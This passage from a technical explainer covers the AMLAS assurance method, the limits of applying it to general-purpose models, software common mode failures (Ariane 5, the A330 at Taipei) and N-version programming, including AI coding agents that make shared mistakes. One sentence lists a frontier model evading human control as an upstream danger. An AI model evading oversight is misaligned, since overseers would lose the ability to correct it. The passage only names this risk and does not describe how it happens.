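In the example, the photographs come from Germany, so the developers must remove signs that British roads do not use. They then use DeepCert, a verification tool from 2021, to find out how much simulated fog the model can handle. This is progress on the 2019 problem of relating proofs to real conditions, if the simulated fog is realistic. But Paterson and colleagues say that such proofs still do not scale to the networks in many industrial applications.

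Researchers have applied AMLAS to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, to automatic braking for pedestrians and to a satellite system that detects wildfires. They also applied it to a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, but clinical use revealed hazards the designers had not foreseen, and the team had to return to its hazard analysis. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little on its map of the tissue.

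These case studies show that people can use the method, but the authors were still evaluating how well it produces clear safety cases. They also say nobody has settled how to justify the data desiderata from a safety perspective. A developer may be able to show that a data set is Balanced but not how much safer this makes the car.

Paterson and colleagues name Dstl's booklet as an example of defence guidance that AMLAS has supported. The booklet's reference list does not include AMLAS.

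### General-purpose models

Paterson and colleagues state that AMLAS is mainly for traditional machine learning and not for generative models such as large language models. The developers of a road-sign classifier choose its photographs and loss function and can record their reasons, but a company that buys access to a large language model cannot make these choices.

Companies are nevertheless putting these models into safety-critical systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, mention conversational assistants in clinics and real-time explanations of decisions in self-driving cars. They warn that the complex way developers build general-purpose models can exceed the limits of established assurance methods, which depend on a specific context.

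If a carmaker replaces its road-sign classifier with a general-purpose model from a supplier, it probably cannot check whether the training data was Relevant, Complete, Balanced or Accurate. It can collect its own verification photographs, but if they have appeared online, the supplier may already have trained the model on them. AMLAS also relies on a log of the developers' decisions during training, which the carmaker will not have unless the supplier shares it. Faults in reused models were one of 35 open challenges in 2019, but for this carmaker they affect most of the first two stages.

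Verification and deployment are more manageable. The carmaker can test the model on British signs in fog and rain, and can add monitors and safe substitutes. This is easier for road signs than for a medical assistant, because engineers can check a speed limit against a map but have no list of acceptable answers to a patient's question. Updates are another difficulty, because AMLAS requires developers to repeat the deployment checks whenever the model changes, and a customer can do this only if the supplier announces the change.

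The supplier may have its own safety evidence, but that evidence often concerns different dangers. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" for traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people will use it. The survey is downstream work. "Upstream" work on frontier models usually considers dangers that do not depend on one application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make bombs. Evidence that a model refuses to help make bombs does not show, for example, that it can recognise a stop sign.

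In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about safety cases for frontier AI "nascent". They define a safety case as specific to "a given context". A general-purpose model can be used in many contexts, so a carmaker or hospital would still need to make a safety case for its own use of the model.

The 2019 survey allows a human to act as the monitor and check the model's answers. But Habli, Hawkins and colleagues point out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that human oversight can fail because people cannot see how the AI reached its decision, or because they do not feel safe in their organisation disagreeing with it.

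## Why backup copies of software can fail together

A safe substitute for a wrong output is useful only if it still works when the main program fails. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) examine common mode failures, in which a single event makes supposedly independent backup items fail together. All three worked at Dstl, and they wrote mainly about future aircraft.

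A second pump is a real backup because two identical pumps seldom wear out on the same day. Software faults come from mistakes in the requirements, design or code rather than from wear, so every copy contains them. If two copies receive an input that triggers one of these faults, both fail in the same way at the same time. The second copy helps if a processor breaks, but it does not protect against faults in the software itself.

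### Two channels

Suppose an aircraft has two channels, and the software in each fails on one flight in 1,000. The aircraft is in danger only if both fail on the same flight, and the chance of that depends almost entirely on how much the channels have in common.

| Relationship between the channels | Chance that both fail | Double failures per million flights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully independent | 0.001 × 0.001 | 1 |
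| A tenth of each channel's failures come from a shared fault | 0.0001 + (0.0009 × 0.0009) | About 101 |
| Identical software and inputs | 0.001 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, 90% of each channel's failures are still independent, yet the pair fails about 100 times as often as it would if all failures were independent. The shared fault causes 100 of the 101 double failures, so removing the other faults would hardly reduce the total.

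The size of the shared part is very hard to measure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The target for the Boeing 777's flight computers was no more than one dangerous failure in ten billion flight hours. At that rate, a single test rig would have to run for more than a million years, on average, before one occurred.

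### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. It had two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units tried to convert a number that was too big for a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

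The number came from a routine that aligned the sensors before launch and had no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4, engineers let the routine run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it. Ariane 5 also flew much faster horizontally early in its flight, so the number grew larger than it had ever been on Ariane 4.

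Engineers had found seven variables that could cause an error of this kind, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they thought the values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody tested the units with that trajectory.

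The overflow alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software exception. That rule is reasonable if a random hardware fault has broken one unit and the other is healthy. Here, as the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board pointed out, it switched off two healthy units that could have continued to give their best estimates. The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the changes that followed, including testing the units' electronics on realistic trajectories and ending these shutdowns.

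### The A330 at Taipei

An Airbus A330 has three primary flight control computers. Each has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which separately calculate how far the rudder should move. If the two answers differ by too much, the computer takes itself out of service.

On 14 June 2020, China Airlines flight CI202 landed at Taipei with 87 people on board. At touchdown, the computers switch from in-flight steering rules to ground rules. The pilot was using the rudder pedals at that moment, and the computers' channels were badly out of step, according to the Taiwanese investigators' findings reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network, an online accident database. Software safety engineer Dewi Daniels explains in a mailing-list post, *A real-world Byzantine failure* (2021), that the paired channels disagreed because they read different input values. The title refers to a classic computing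 problem about components that receive conflicting information.

The first computer shut down. Control passed to the second and then the third, but their channels were also out of sync, and both shut down. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet from the end of the runway.

Ashmore and colleagues note that this software had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another event of this type. That record is good evidence that the triggering conditions are rare, but not that only one computer will fail when they occur.

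In September 2025, the European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to upgrade the flight control computers on listed A330-941s, a newer variant, within 12 months. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025) gives the same root cause for a triple failure at touchdown, though it does not name the flight.

### Defences and their limits

The first defence against software faults is careful development to a standard such as DO-178C. This removes many of them, but some remain even after the software has been in service for years.

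Designers can also give each copy different inputs, for example from sensors in different parts of the aircraft. The faults that survive testing usually affect only small parts of the input space, so a slightly different input may avoid them. But working sensors on the same aircraft measure nearly the same thing. On Ariane 5, separate sensors would presumably have measured much the same speed, so both units would still have failed. Designers could add artificial noise to the inputs, but it is hard to change an input enough to help without changing what it means.

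**Recovery blocks** keep a second version of a piece of code in reserve. The program saves its state, runs the first version and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state and runs the second version. The acceptance test is a weak point because it can miss errors. For instance, a test that checks only whether a list is in order would accept a sorted list with an entry missing. Writing two really different versions of a small block can also be difficult, and rewinding one task can force others to rewind.

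Ashmore and colleagues report a 1985 experiment on a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines, which professional programmers wrote to normal commercial standards. Recovery blocks dealt adequately with 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. The experimenters thought the figure would have been higher without problems in their prototype mechanism for saving and rewinding. Recovery blocks also made the program larger and slower, and increased its memory use.

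In **N-version programming**, separate teams write several versions of the software, which all run at once, and a voter or other adjudicator combines their outputs. This cannot correct a mistake in the requirements, because every team works from the same ones. With **self-checking versions**, each component tests its own output or compares two versions internally. If a component finds a problem, another takes over. The A330's computers checked themselves this way, and the check failed in all three.

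A watchdog timer, usually a piece of hardware, can restart the processor if the software does not send it a signal at regular intervals. This deals well with crashes and endless loops, but the timer will not detect wrong answers from a program that still signals on time.

A restart also has to be possible, and the cause of the failure has to have gone away. In another of the paper's cases, all the computers on a military aircraft failed and restarted as it passed Mach 1. The aircraft had enough momentum to keep flying until they restarted, and the pilot did not notice. Restarting Ariane 5's units would not have helped, because a rocket's orientation is too difficult to recalculate after a shutdown.

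### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of N-version programming in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Ashmore and colleagues misdate it to 1996. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson date the journal paper to January 1986, and they had run the tests in 1984.

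Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students used the same specification but worked separately. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million cases. The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases.

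Two or more of the 27 programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering data. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not think any of the shared faults came from an unclear specification. Students at both universities made them, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made several.

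The programs had at most 1,004 lines and dealt with a single problem, so Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold everywhere. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works.

Ashmore and colleagues add that software written by students and hobby programmers differs from software developed under a rigorous aircraft process. A strict process might catch shared mistakes, but its limits on code complexity might also push teams towards the same solution. They cite a 2006 study of more than 36,000 programs from a programming website, which found that multiple versions help less as the individual versions become more reliable. If that applies to aircraft, diversity helps least in the most carefully developed software.

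### Two airliners

The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, uses two types of flight control computer with different processors. Each type has separate control and monitoring software, making four different programs. One working computer is enough to control the aircraft. Airbus developed all four programs to the strictest civil standard of the time and treated their differences as an extra precaution, not as a reason to do less work on each.

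By December 1992 the fleet had flown 1.5 million hours. On one flight the air conditioning failed, and both computers of one type overheated because they contained a batch of substandard components. The computers of the other type took over, so having a second design did protect against this common mode hardware failure.

Boeing's 777 has three identical flight computers, each with three different processors. Separate teams wrote the software for each processor, but they all used Ada and worked from the same requirements. On an earlier Boeing project that led to this design, the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that most of the 777's diversity comes from its processors and compilers, and that nobody can rely on design diversity to protect against software common mode failures.

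### Assessing a design

Ashmore and colleagues found no agreed way to judge how well a design is protected, so they proposed 11 criteria. One concerns the development process, five the inputs or conditions that might trigger a failure, and five the resulting output. They also rated how much each of eight protections helps with each criterion. The protections are fault prevention, partitioning, data diversity, input checking, design diversity, failure detection, failure recovery and extensive testing.

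The answers below illustrate how some of the criteria might apply to the A320. They are not an assessment by Airbus or by Ashmore and colleagues.

| Criterion | Protection on the A320 | Remaining concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development process | Strictest civil standard of its time | Some faults may survive |
| Interference from other software | Separate computers | An assessor would ask about partitions inside each one |
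| Unusual condition that persists, such as inverted flight | Four different programs | Restarting will not help, so the tests must cover it |
| No output from one computer | Another takes over | The others may have the same fault |
| Recognised wrong output from every computer | Mechanical control of pitch and yaw | Airbus does not count this towards its safety targets |
| Unrecognised wrong output from every computer | Four different programs | A wrong requirement could make all four agree |

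The problem in the last row is the hardest to deal with. The A320 detects failures by comparing the outputs of its control and monitoring programs, so if both correctly implement the same wrong requirement, their outputs match and the error goes undetected. For this criterion, the paper gives its top rating only to extensive testing, preferably by software engineers working with experts in flying.

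The authors call their ratings subjective and warn against analysing the table too closely. Their explanation is inconsistent in at least one place. They write that different inputs would not be expected to help with an unusual condition that persists, but two sentences later they write that different inputs may help. They had already used the criteria on a platform they do not name. Their main recommendation is to combine several protections wherever a common mode failure could be dangerous, but they offer no formula for how much safety a combination provides.

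### Models trained on the same data

Cost is one of the main objections to writing software several times. Madahar and Ashmore (2019), in *Rethinking Diversity in the Context of Autonomous Systems*, argue that machine learning could weaken this objection, because developers can produce another model much more cheaply than another hand-written program. They also expect more benefit from diversity, since it is hard to write precise requirements for autonomous behaviour and different models may do well in different situations. They consider diversity within one vehicle and across a fleet.

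A second model that is easy to make may not be very independent, though. In the machine learning survey, Ashmore and colleagues treat training data as a form of requirements. Two models that learn from the same photographs are therefore much like two teams working from the same specification. Both may learn the same false clue, such as the hedge behind the stop signs, even if their designs are quite different. The survey lists the independence of such models as an open problem.

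In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) examined the related question of whether different AI models make the same mistakes when they write software. They gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents using 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

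Many programs again made a mistake in geometry. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. Switching to a different agent often didn't change which cases failed. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different agents where both had at least one failure, the two programs failed on exactly the same cases.

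Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. But one very poor program failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that program. The worst groups still failed on 419 cases, because at least two of their three programs had the same fault.

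This experiment tested programs that models wrote, not the errors models make when they run, so it can't show how often two road-sign classifiers would misread the same sign. But it suggests that a different supplier or programming language is weak evidence of independence.

The survey also leaves open a problem that arises with fleets. Suppose 10,000 cars meet a new kind of street lighting, and each model has a 1% chance of misreading signs under it. If all the cars use the same model, the whole fleet has a 1% chance of failing together. If the operator divides the cars equally among four fully independent models, the chance that at least one group fails rises to almost 4%, but the chance that all four fail is one in 100 million. The average number of affected cars is 100 either way.

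With four models instead of one, the operator would see smaller but more frequent failures and a much lower risk of losing the whole fleet at once, and would have to assure and update all four. If all four learned from the same photographs, the chance of losing the whole fleet could be anywhere from one in 100 million to one in 100.
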